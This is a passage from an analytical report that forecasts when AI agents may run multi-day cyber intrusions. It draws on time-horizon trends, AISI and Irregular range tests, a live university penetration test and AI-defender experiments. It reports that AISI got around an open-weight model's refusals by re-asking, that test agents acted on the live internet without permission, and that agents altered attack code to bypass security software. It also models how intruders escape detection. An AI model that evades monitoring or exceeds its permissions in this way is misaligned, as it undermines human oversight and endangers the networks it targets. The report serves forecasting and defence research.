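That is 1.6 doublings beyond a horizon of 40 hours, which would take another nine months at Lyptus's recent rate. A 90% success rate needs a horizon of about 263 hours. After that, each tenfold cut in the failure rate (to 99% success, then 99.9%) needs a horizon about ten times as long, which takes another 19 months.

Ord had some evidence for this model. Its exponential curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's logistic curve did, with one adjustable number per AI model instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR measured a ratio of about 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Under the model, halving the risk per minute doubles every horizon, which explains why METR found nearly identical doubling times at both levels, 212 and 213 days.

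It also has a plausible mechanism. If a task is a series of subtasks and failing any one of them means failing the whole task, as in the ten-stage intrusion described earlier, the success rate falls exponentially with the task's length.

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) describes how Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. This curve has a second parameter, k, which sets how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every model, and mostly around 0.6. The added flexibility guarantees a fit at least as good, but it would not by itself put k on the same side of 1 for every model.

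The average risk may fall because some tasks are riskier per minute than others, as Ord pointed out in his first paper, and not because agents get more careful as they work. Agents fail the riskier tasks early, which leaves the safer ones, so the average falls even if the risk within each task is constant. This seems likely for hacking, where the result can depend on whether a model knows a certain trick. A constant rate could then still be right for one particular 40-hour intrusion, but the forecaster would need the half-life for that kind of intrusion, which nobody has measured.

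The Weibull curve, in terms of the 50% horizon H, is P = 2^(−(t/H)^k). The table compares the three curves for a 40-hour task, using k = 0.6 for the Weibull curve and the steepness b = 0.6 from the earlier examples for the logistic curve.

| Curve | Success rate with a 10.5-hour horizon | 50% horizon needed for 80% success | Months from the 50% date to the 80% date, at 5.7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
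| Constant failure rate | 7% | 124 hours | 9 |
| Weibull | 21% | 265 hours | 16 |
| Logistic | 24% | 198 hours | 13 |

The constant-rate model predicts the lowest chance of success on tasks far longer than an agent's horizon, but the earliest date for the agent to become reliable. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. At 80%, the three curves differ by only about seven months, so forecasts at that level can still be useful.

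How reliable an agent has to be depends on who uses it. AISI paid roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens on Opus 4.6. At that price, a criminal could attack 100 different companies once each for $8,500, and with a 7% success rate would expect to get into seven, if the attempts were independent. A spy who wants one particular network, and whose failed attempt may warn the defenders, needs a much higher success rate. A forecast of when agents will succeed half the time therefore gives a date that is too late for attackers like the criminal and too early for those like the spy.

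### Steady, faster or slower growth

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant. One reason to expect this is that horizons have grown exponentially since GPT-2, through large changes in how developers train models. AISI's cyber trend and METR's software trend have also had similar slopes since late 2024. In Hamilton's analysis, k hardly changed as models improved, and the gains came from a lower risk of failure throughout the task. This is what one would expect if a single process were lengthening the horizon at all success levels.

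The best evidence for faster growth is that doubling times have shortened in both AISI's and Lyptus's data. The models of April 2026 then exceeded even AISI's faster trend. Lyptus's researchers also think they underestimate the rate of progress, because models do better with larger token budgets. Growth may also speed up if AI agents accelerate the research that produces their successors.

There is also a mathematical argument for an upward bend. If an agent were at least as reliable as experts at every task length, and evaluators scored it relative to them, its horizon would be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before then. The argument can't be used to date that change, and agents still seem some way from matching experts at every length. Hamilton's estimate of k for humans is about 0.37, which implies that people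 would do better on very long tasks than an agent with the same 50% horizon.

However, progress may be fastest on tasks that are easy to check, such as finding a hidden flag. Ord's reason is that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success) works best on tasks a computer can score. Models may improve more slowly at harder work. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any of the hardest, "Elite" challenges.

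Cost is a weaker reason to expect a slowdown, at least for tasks of up to 40 hours. AISI found that each doubling of human time raises the tokens needed by 60 to 100%. If that holds, going from its longest task, at 12 hours, to one of 40 hours would multiply the tokens by 2.3 to 3.3, which most serious attackers could afford. Cost may be a bigger obstacle for developers, because training on long tasks means paying for many attempts, most of which fail.

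The next table shows how much these arguments change the 80% date, starting from AISI's two mid-2026 estimates. The faster rate is a doubling every 2.9 months, implied by AISI's steeper line at 50 million tokens, and the slower rate is AISI's old estimate of a doubling every 8 months.

| Doubling time from mid-2026 | From 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | From 14 hours (50 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
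| 2.9 months (faster) | Mid-2027 | Late 2026 |
| 4.7 months (steady) | Early 2028 | Early 2027 |
| 8 months (slower) | Spring 2029 | Mid-2027 |

With a starting horizon of two hours, the projected dates for fast and slow growth differ by almost two years. With a starting horizon of 14 hours, they differ by about eight months, and even slow growth gives a date no later than mid-2027. The right-hand column is more relevant to the threat because an attacker can choose the larger budget, but its starting point is less certain. Early 2027 to early 2028 seems a reasonable central range for an 80% horizon of 40 hours on self-contained tasks. This range does not account for the need for stealth or for defenders who respond.

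### The lag of open-weight models

These dates apply to the best closed models, whose developers can watch for misuse and ban users. For models that anyone can download, the forecaster adds a lag:

open-weight date = closed-model date + lag.

Adding Lyptus's lag of 5.7 months to November 2027 gives about May 2028.

In July 2026, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, with a longer lag on simulated networks than on self-contained tasks. On the networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has few networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The longer lag may still be more relevant to a multi-day forecast.

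GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on self-contained tasks, which allows a rough check. If GLM-5.2 had the 3.2-hour horizon that Lyptus measured for Opus 4.6 in June 2026, and open-weight models double theirs every 5.7 months, they will reach 40 hours around March 2028. AISI did not try to maximize the performance of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones could also grow. If closed models return to their old rate of improvement after the jump of April 2026, and open-weight models never make that jump, the lag grows by the number of months the jump was worth. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview's jump was worth about seven months, which would turn a four-month lag into one of about eleven. If open-weight developers instead find the same methods a few months later, the lag returns to its earlier length.

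The lag matters more because open-weight models are cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models they came closest to. Safeguards also offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, no longer believe that anyone can keep powerful hacking capabilities out of malicious hands.

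### Official judgements

AISI publishes the curve that readers are most likely to extrapolate, but does not use it to forecast dates. In its May 2026 post, AISI says the evidence does not show how the pace of progress will change, when AI will reach any given level of capability, or how well the results carry over to defended systems. Its caution is understandable because two new models had just exceeded its latest trend. Readers will extend the curve anyway, and a calculation with stated assumptions is easier to correct than an impression from a chart.

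The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, makes dated judgements that are not based on time horizons. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled people would have to stay involved. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a probability of about 25 to 35%. The trend data of the time was consistent with this judgement, since Peters's six-minute horizon and five-month doubling time put a 40-hour horizon in early 2029. The NCSC also warned that technical surprise was likely.

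The NCSC's newer judgements run to 2028 and are more worrying, but they address different questions. In June 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, said attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC went further in its annual review in November, judging it highly likely (80 to 90% in the same vocabulary) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026). It gave the same probability to China, Russia and other states routinely using AI in cyber operations for their political aims.

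All of these could come true without any agent having a 40-hour horizon. Exploiting known flaws on a large scale mostly means repeating short tasks against many targets, and a human team can use AI-written malware in an attack that it otherwise runs itself. They could also fail to come true even if a model reaches that horizon, because its developer keeps it from attackers or because attackers get what they want by simpler means. The 2028 judgements are compatible with almost every date in the tables, so they can't help a forecaster choose between them.

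The 2025 judgement is the closest official equivalent of the multi-day forecast, because it concerns full automation. It doesn't define "advanced", so it can't be converted into hours, but it does give a date by which it can be checked against actual attacks. The NCSC's warnings about the present have since become more urgent. In June 2026 it and the other Five Eyes agencies said in a joint statement that they expected advanced models to raise cyber risk within months, according to the summary in Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). In December the title of an NCSC blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, described the change as having already happened.

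## Tests on whole networks

The dates projected so far are for self-contained tasks, and a model could be good at those without being able to link them into an intrusion. Since 2025, researchers have gathered some direct evidence on this by running agents against whole networks, most of them simulated and one real.

AISI built its own ranges for much the same reason. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that public capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and unrealistic to test advanced systems, and hardly represented defensive monitoring. AISI's first ranges addressed the lack of complexity more than the lack of monitoring.

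### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, the simulated company network, has around 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections), according to The Decoder. The agent starts inside the network without passwords or accounts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack. That is two and a half working days, so The Last Ones only just counts as multi-day.

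In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Without the three complete runs, its average falls to about 18, only slightly above Opus 4.6's.

Models probably got stuck at a few hard steps. If every step carried the same risk of failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete the range about 22% of the time, but Opus 4.6 never completed it in ten runs. Even with equal risk at every step, ten failures in a row would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence. It fits the earlier finding that whether a model can do one particular thing often matters more than how long the task is.

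By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The earlier checkpoint had failed every attempt, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failures are weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint found Cooling Tower harder than The Last Ones, although Cooling Tower has fewer than a quarter as many steps. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and AISI's two posts give no human completion time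 for Cooling Tower that could be used instead.

Both of these ranges were undefended, and an agent was not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once given access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Predicting The Last Ones from a time horizon

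GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 10.5 hours on self-contained tasks, with 10 million tokens per task. On a success curve with a steepness of 0.6, it should complete a 20-hour task, the estimated length of The Last Ones, about 36% of the time. AISI ran the model on The Last Ones ten times with up to 10 million tokens, and it never finished.

If the ten runs were independent, a model with a 36% chance of success on each would fail all ten about 1% of the time. But repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way, so ten failures on one range may not be much more informative than a single failure, which is the more likely outcome for such a model. The result suggests that the 10.5-hour horizon was too long for work of this kind, but it isn't enough to establish this on its own.

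The prediction is more accurate for the strongest models. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of about 14 hours for mid-2026, with 50 million tokens per task. On the same curve, a model with that horizon would complete a 20-hour task about 75% of the time. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded 60% of the time, with up to 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 succeeded 30% of the time, considerably less than the trend for the best models predicts.

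The calculation can also be run backwards, to estimate a horizon from the results on the range.

| Model | Completed runs | Plausible success rate (95% interval) | Implied 50% horizon | Range for the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 7.5 hours | 1–41 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 7.5 hours | 1–41 hours |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 32 hours | 6–200 hours |

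These ranges are so wide that they rule out very little. They also depend on the steepness and the 20-hour estimate of expert time being exact. If an expert would need 40 hours, every horizon in the table doubles. Ten runs on each of a dozen networks would be much more informative than 120 runs on this one, because they would show how much success varies between networks that take experts a similar amount of time.

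### From short tasks to scenarios

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of whole attacks, comes closer to that because it has ten scenarios. Irregular also tests models on short tasks, which it calls "atomic", so its results cover both separate skills and whole operations.

The table repeats the earlier calculation for a ten-stage intrusion with these scores, but assumes a chain of twelve tasks, half about networks and half about finding and exploiting flaws. The number twelve is invented, and was chosen because it fits GPT-5.6 Sol.

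| Model | Short network tasks | Short vulnerability tasks | Predicted success on a chain of twelve | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 72% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59% |

The chain fits the results for GPT-5.3 Codex as well as those for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a 6% chance of completing each of ten scenarios would complete none of them about half the time, so the gap between 86% on short tasks and zero on scenarios is less surprising than it looks.

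GPT-6 Astra's results don't fit this calculation. It scored 100% on both skills in the table, which predicts success on a chain of any length, but it failed in about 40% of its attempts. Something other than those two skills must have stopped it. The cause may have been evasion, the third kind of short task, on which it scored only 52%, or it may have been planning. Irregular found that GPT-5.3 Codex often identified a plausible way in, but then lost track of its reasoning between stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Models have few chances to make such mistakes in a self-contained puzzle.

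The short tasks may also have become too easy to measure GPT-6 Astra. There are only 22, so even a perfect score is compatible with a real failure rate of several per cent. Failing that often at each step would considerably lower the chance of completing a long chain.

Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. An attacker who can try repeatedly would care more about that figure than about the 59% average.

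The rise from 27% to 59% equals about 2.3 doublings of the horizon on a curve with a steepness of 0.6, or more if the scenarios vary a lot in difficulty. At AISI's February rate of 4.7 months per doubling, that should have taken nearly 11 months. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra followed less than five months later. This is only one comparison between two models from one company, and Irregular does not state how long it let them run. But it is some evidence that the ability to link steps together was improving faster in 2026 than the old trend on self-contained tasks would predict.

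### Agents and professionals on a live network

Simulated networks tend to be tidier than real ones, and their builders know that an AI will be the attacker. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a real network in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. A large research university let them test its computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. Each participant started with an account that had a student's permissions. The university required regular patching on all systems, and intrusion detection and centralised logging on the more sensitive ones.

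Ten security professionals took part for a flat fee of $2,000 and committed to at least ten hours of work. The researchers ran six existing agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS, on the same network. ARTEMIS is a scaffold in which a supervising model hands out work to any number of sub-agents, keeps notes and a task list, and checks findings before submitting them. Participants earned points for each flaw they found, with more for severe or technically difficult flaws.

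The better of two ARTEMIS configurations came second overall with 95 points, behind one professional with 111 and ahead of the other nine. Nine of its eleven submissions were valid. It raised more false alarms than the best professionals did, and the agents also had trouble with programs with graphical interfaces. Most of the existing agents did badly. Two refused the task, one stalled during reconnaissance, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, treated the task as finished within 20 minutes.

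The study also allows a direct test of whether puzzle scores predict performance on a network. The researchers ran GPT-5 on CyBench's competition puzzles in two scaffolds.

| Setup | CyBench success rate | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 in CyAgent, a simple scaffold | 45.9% | 19.4 |

The difference is about one task on CyBench but almost threefold on the network. Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep going in a large, messy environment, but doesn't add to its knowledge of security. Models don't need that help with puzzles on a single machine. A horizon measured on such puzzles could therefore miss a large improvement that comes from the scaffold alone.

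Puzzle scores didn't predict the models' ranking well either. The second-place configuration ran its sub-agents on Claude Sonnet 4, which had scored 35% on CyBench in the simple scaffold, well below GPT-5. That configuration still beat the all-GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS by 42 points. Its use of five different models as supervisors may partly explain the lead. Each configuration had only one scored run, so luck could also account for some of the gap.

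These results don't show that the agents of 2025 had a ten-hour horizon. ARTEMIS worked for 16 hours, and the researchers counted the first ten, but it spent that time finding separate flaws rather than pursuing one distant goal. In METR's terms, that is a set of shorter tasks. ARTEMIS also ran nearly three sub-agents at once on average, and up to eight, which helps on a network of 8,000 machines. Every professional found at least one critical flaw there. The university's staff also knew about the test. One of them watched the network for problems, while a researcher followed each agent and could stop it at any time.

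The study's researchers recorded how long each professional was actively typing, and this did not correlate with success. Some people started a scan and came back later for the results, while others explored by hand as their scans ran. The time an expert takes is therefore an imperfect measure of effort, since two experts can put very different amounts of labour into the same ten hours.

### Zero Energy

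Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate domains for the company's general business, administrators and researchers. The protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated security software on each machine.

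Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no attack route planted by its designers, so nobody could be sure in advance that a way through existed. The agents began on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no credentials for it. AISI's only instruction was to take administrative control of the Windows machines in the research domain.

| Model | Successful runs | Median run time | Median cost |
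|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault in AISI's infrastructure, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 also says AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

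Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way in its ranges before. Like an intruder, and unlike players of a capture-the-flag task, the models had to decide which lines of enquiry were worth pursuing.

The most important limitation is that a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services from the start, when they should first have had to break into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no credentials, but in effect they began with a foothold. Zero Energy therefore tested roughly the same part of an intrusion as The Last Ones, the part after entry, but on a much better protected network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

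Other conditions also made the range easier than a well-run company's network:

- Nobody was watching. The automated protection worked, but there was no security team and no human or AI response to an incident.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features because it didn't work well inside the simulation.
- The systems' software updates dated from before September 2026.
- The goal was narrow. The agents did not have to steal data, cause damage or keep their access.

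The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and no forgotten old systems. This could make an attack easier, because there is less to search, or harder, because there is less to exploit.

AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right choice because the forecast is about what models can do, but the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra restricts help with hacking.

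OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. A model can reach that level in two ways, one of which is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating. But Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right if "hardened" means something different in each. Irregular's hardest challenges used current commercial products, whereas Zero Energy was a carefully configured network that lacked some protections and accidentally gave the attacker a head start.

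### How long Zero Energy would take a person

To place Zero Energy on the scale of time horizons, a forecaster needs to know how long an expert would take to complete it. Zorz, Thesis9 and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, all report on the test in detail, but none gives a human time. AISI calls the range significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference.

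Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, as Thesis9 points out. The ratio between the five months it took to design, build and secure Zero Energy and the five-hour run therefore can't be used to estimate a horizon, although some press coverage compared the two.

The agents' run time can't serve as the measure of task length either, because the 40-hour target refers to human working time. GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours is slightly longer than the target, but GPT-6.2 Astra took only 15.4 hours for the same task.

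The 42.6 hours do show that an agent can work for nearly two days in a simulation without human help. It achieved the requested result in every run that AISI's infrastructure allowed it to finish. In February, GPT-5.3 Codex could not maintain a plan across the stages of a scenario. Losing track of a plan over a long run now seems a much weaker reason to expect agents to fail at multi-day operations.

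Measuring the human time would cost little compared with five months of construction. At $100 an hour, the top rate in the Lyptus recruitment notice, three experts could each spend a 40-hour week on Zero Energy for $12,000. Even if none of them got in, the result would put a rough lower limit on the length of the task.

### The results against the projections

The Last Ones does have a human completion time, so it is the best test of the projected dates. The table shows when three of the trends described earlier would have reached a 50% horizon of 20 hours.

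| Trend | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date of a 20-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 6 minutes, June 2025 | 5 months | August 2028 |
| Lyptus, 2 million tokens | 3.1 hours, February 2026 | 5.7 months | May 2027 |
| Lyptus, 10 million tokens | 10.5 hours, February 2026 | 5.7 months | July 2026 |

The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed the range in more than half of its attempts by May 2026. That is two months before the date from Lyptus's larger token budget, a year before the date from the smaller one, and more than two years before the date from Peters's trend. Results from one range can't establish that the 50% horizon for network attacks in general had reached 20 hours. But all three trends gave dates that were too late, and the error was smaller when the token budget was closer to what an attacker could use.

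Zero Energy supports the same conclusion about budgets, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run there used 73 million tokens, 29 times the cap under which AISI estimates horizons. A forecast based on the capped figures describes an agent that would have had to stop after using about 3% of those tokens.

The human completion time for Zero Energy is missing, so it is unclear what the result means for the 40-hour target. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. If the network would take an expert 40 hours or more, a model was completing a task of the target length with roughly 80% reliability in November 2026, slightly before the central range of early 2027 to early 2028. If it would take an expert only 15 hours, the result is about what AISI's mid-2026 estimate of a 14-hour horizon would predict. Both times seem realistic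 for a network that experts hardened but nobody defended.

The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure to GPT-6 Astra's complete success is weaker evidence about the pace of progress than it appears, because on a single network one new ability can turn certain failure into certain success. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had a 20% chance on each run and was unlucky, a curve with a steepness of 0.6 would require more than four doublings to reach GPT-6 Astra's results, or about 20 months at AISI's February rate. The models came out less than five months apart, but that steepness describes a suite of many different tasks, where gains on some average out with stagnation on others. The CyScenarioBench results are a better guide because they average over ten scenarios, and they imply growth about twice as fast as the February trend.

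Henry de Zoete, chief executive of AISI, which built the range, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for a lot longer. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year. AISI has more data on AI hacking than almost anyone, so its surprise is a reason to give more weight to the earlier projected dates, at least for networks that nobody is defending.

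## Stealth, responding defenders and operational security

No defenders were watching when GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, and none watch when an agent solves a capture-the-flag task. Evaluators check only whether the agent got the flag. It can make any amount of noise, repeat a failed step as often as its token budget allows, and rely on the target staying the same. A real intruder has none of these freedoms, because defenders can notice the intrusion, cut off access and trace who is responsible.

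A critic could accept every published time horizon but reject the dates projected from them, because the horizons measure how well a model finds its way through a system that never reacts. A model could improve at that for years without getting any better at avoiding detection. Training might even make it worse at avoiding detection if the developer rewards it for each flag and never penalises it for setting off an alarm. A forecaster could correct for horizons that were too long by some factor, but if this criticism is right, extending the trend gives no date at all for an intrusion into a defended network.

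AISI's cyber ranges can't yet show how well agents perform against defenders who respond. In May 2026 AISI said it was adding active cyber defences to its tests, but the Zero Energy test it reported in December still had no one to respond to an alarm.

### Staying unnoticed

A simple model shows how detection affects a long operation. Suppose defenders have the same chance q of noticing the intruder in every hour, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance that the intruder stays unseen for h hours is then

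S = (1 − q)^h.

If an intruder had a 2% chance of being detected each hour, a rate invented for illustration, it would have about a 45% chance of staying undetected for 40 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, which would raise that chance to about 73%, so working faster helps the attacker.

The comparison may overestimate the human's chance of staying undetected. An expert who works from nine to five, Monday to Friday, works 40 hours, but their foothold is in the network for 104. If defenders are as likely to find it at night as during the day, the chance of staying undetected is only 12%.

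An agent can lose the stealth advantage of working faster if it is noisier. Suppose an agent does 40 hours of expert work in 15.4 hours. If its chance of detection is 5.1% per hour, it is as likely to be detected as an intruder who works for 40 hours at 2% per hour. At 10% per hour, the agent stays undetected only 20% of the time. Some detection also depends on what an intruder does rather than how long it takes. If each login attempt carries the same risk of an alert, making the attempts faster doesn't reduce the total risk.

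The true detection rate must vary enormously between victims. As a rough guide, a constant rate of about 0.2% per hour would produce Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, and an intruder would stay unseen for 40 hours about 92% of the time. A rate of about 1% per hour would produce Sophos's three days, and the intruder would stay unseen for 40 hours about 67% of the time. But dwell times include a lot of waiting, and intruders are easier to notice when they are active.

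AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives some direct evidence of how visible agents are. Over two weeks, staff tested several models on a copy of AISI's research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that researcher should not see. One model found a way to do so by chaining five independent steps, using less than £150 in tokens.

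The copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI does not list staying hidden among the agents' goals, so an agent that tried to might have triggered fewer alerts from the advanced system.

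Monitoring has also caught agents in a real incident. In July 2026, AISI's security team learned from unusual data transfers that test agents had been acting on the live internet without permission. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

### Defenders who respond

An alarm harms the attacker only if someone acts on it in time. If defenders need R hours to cut off an intruder they have noticed, the intruder only has to stay unseen for the first h − R hours of an h-hour intrusion. The detection rates and eight-hour response time in the table are invented.

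| Length of the operation | Chance of detection per hour | Chance of staying unseen throughout | Chance of finishing before defenders act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2% | 45% | 52% |
| 15.4 hours | 2% | 73% | 86% |
| 15.4 hours | 10% | 20% | 46% |
| 5.3 hours | 10% | 57% | 100% |

The last row uses 5.3 hours, the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy. An intruder this fast can set off alarms from the first minute and still finish, because nobody acts on them for eight hours. That advantage disappears against defenders who respond within minutes.

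Retrying helps much less when a failed attempt can end the operation. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If attempts were independent, three would give a 66% chance of at least one success, and enough attempts would make success almost certain. If half of all failures raised an alarm that ended the operation, three attempts would give a 44% chance, and even unlimited attempts would give only 46%. For a defended network, GPT-6 Astra's average of 59% on Irregular's scenarios is therefore more relevant than its record of solving nine out of ten at least once.

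Some researchers have begun to test agents against defenders that respond to attacks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacker based on Opus 4.6 against the same networks with and without an AI defender. The defender ran on either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, the security company where most of the researchers work. In the company and military exercises, the defender had administrator passwords, a full plan of the network and a 30-minute head start.

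| Network | Defender | Attacker's result when unopposed | Attacker's result against the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one hour | One agent on one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines, one hour | One or more agents covering every machine | 6 of 6 flags | No flags |
| 30 machines, one hour | One agent on one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines, one hour | One or more agents covering every machine | 20 of 30 flags | No flags |
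| Company exercise | Opus 4.6 | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 machines in 12 h 9 min |
| Company exercise | alias2-mini | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 11 machines in 4 h 45 min |
| Military exercise | Opus 4.6 | 16 machines in about 48 h | No machines in 6 h 53 min |
| Military exercise | alias2-mini | 16 machines in about 48 h | No machines in 4 h 39 min |

The complete defensive wins are less decisive than they look. On the 30-machine network, the defenders kept the attacker out by making every server unreachable, which would also have shut out the company's own staff. In the military exercise, the defended runs lasted less than seven hours. The unopposed attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions, and took only three machines in its first session of about four hours. The researchers stopped the defended runs because the attacker was no longer making progress, so more time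 might not have helped, but the comparison probably overstates the defender's contribution. They attribute the result of the alias2-mini run mostly to protections the network already had.

The company exercise is more informative. Opus 4.6 changed passwords across the network but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system and found a record of the commands that had set the new passwords. The other defender, alias2-mini, noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6. Early detection helped little, because alias2-mini changed no passwords on the main accounts and locked itself out of its own machine after four hours.

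The attackers were also noisy. In the military exercise, Opus 4.6 found 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes and shut the attacker out 16 minutes later. An agent that had learned to avoid detection would presumably have lasted longer.

The company and military exercises had only one defended run per condition. A follow-up, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), reports 20 defended runs of about six hours each, ten on a company range and ten on a military one, again with Opus 4.6 attacking. The attacker succeeded in all ten company runs, and in eight of them it took over the defender's management software and used it to control other machines. All ten military runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, whichever of two models was defending, so the design of the network seems to have mattered more than the choice of defender.

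Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and never completed The Last Ones in ten attempts, so its failures are weak evidence about how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform against the same defenders. Models may also be able to get past automated protection, since *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that models altered their attack code to bypass the security software on target machines.

Range tests could still be more like ordinary working conditions. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) added simulated users, whose normal activity gives defenders more to sort through. Its defending agents ran on a single computer without a separate graphics card, so an automated defender need not be expensive.

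### Avoiding being traced

Operational security is the work attackers do to keep investigators from discovering their identity, tools and infrastructure. A timed task ends when the agent submits the flag, but an investigation may begin weeks later, using records the attacker left behind. A cyber range can't test operational security unless it also simulates the investigation.

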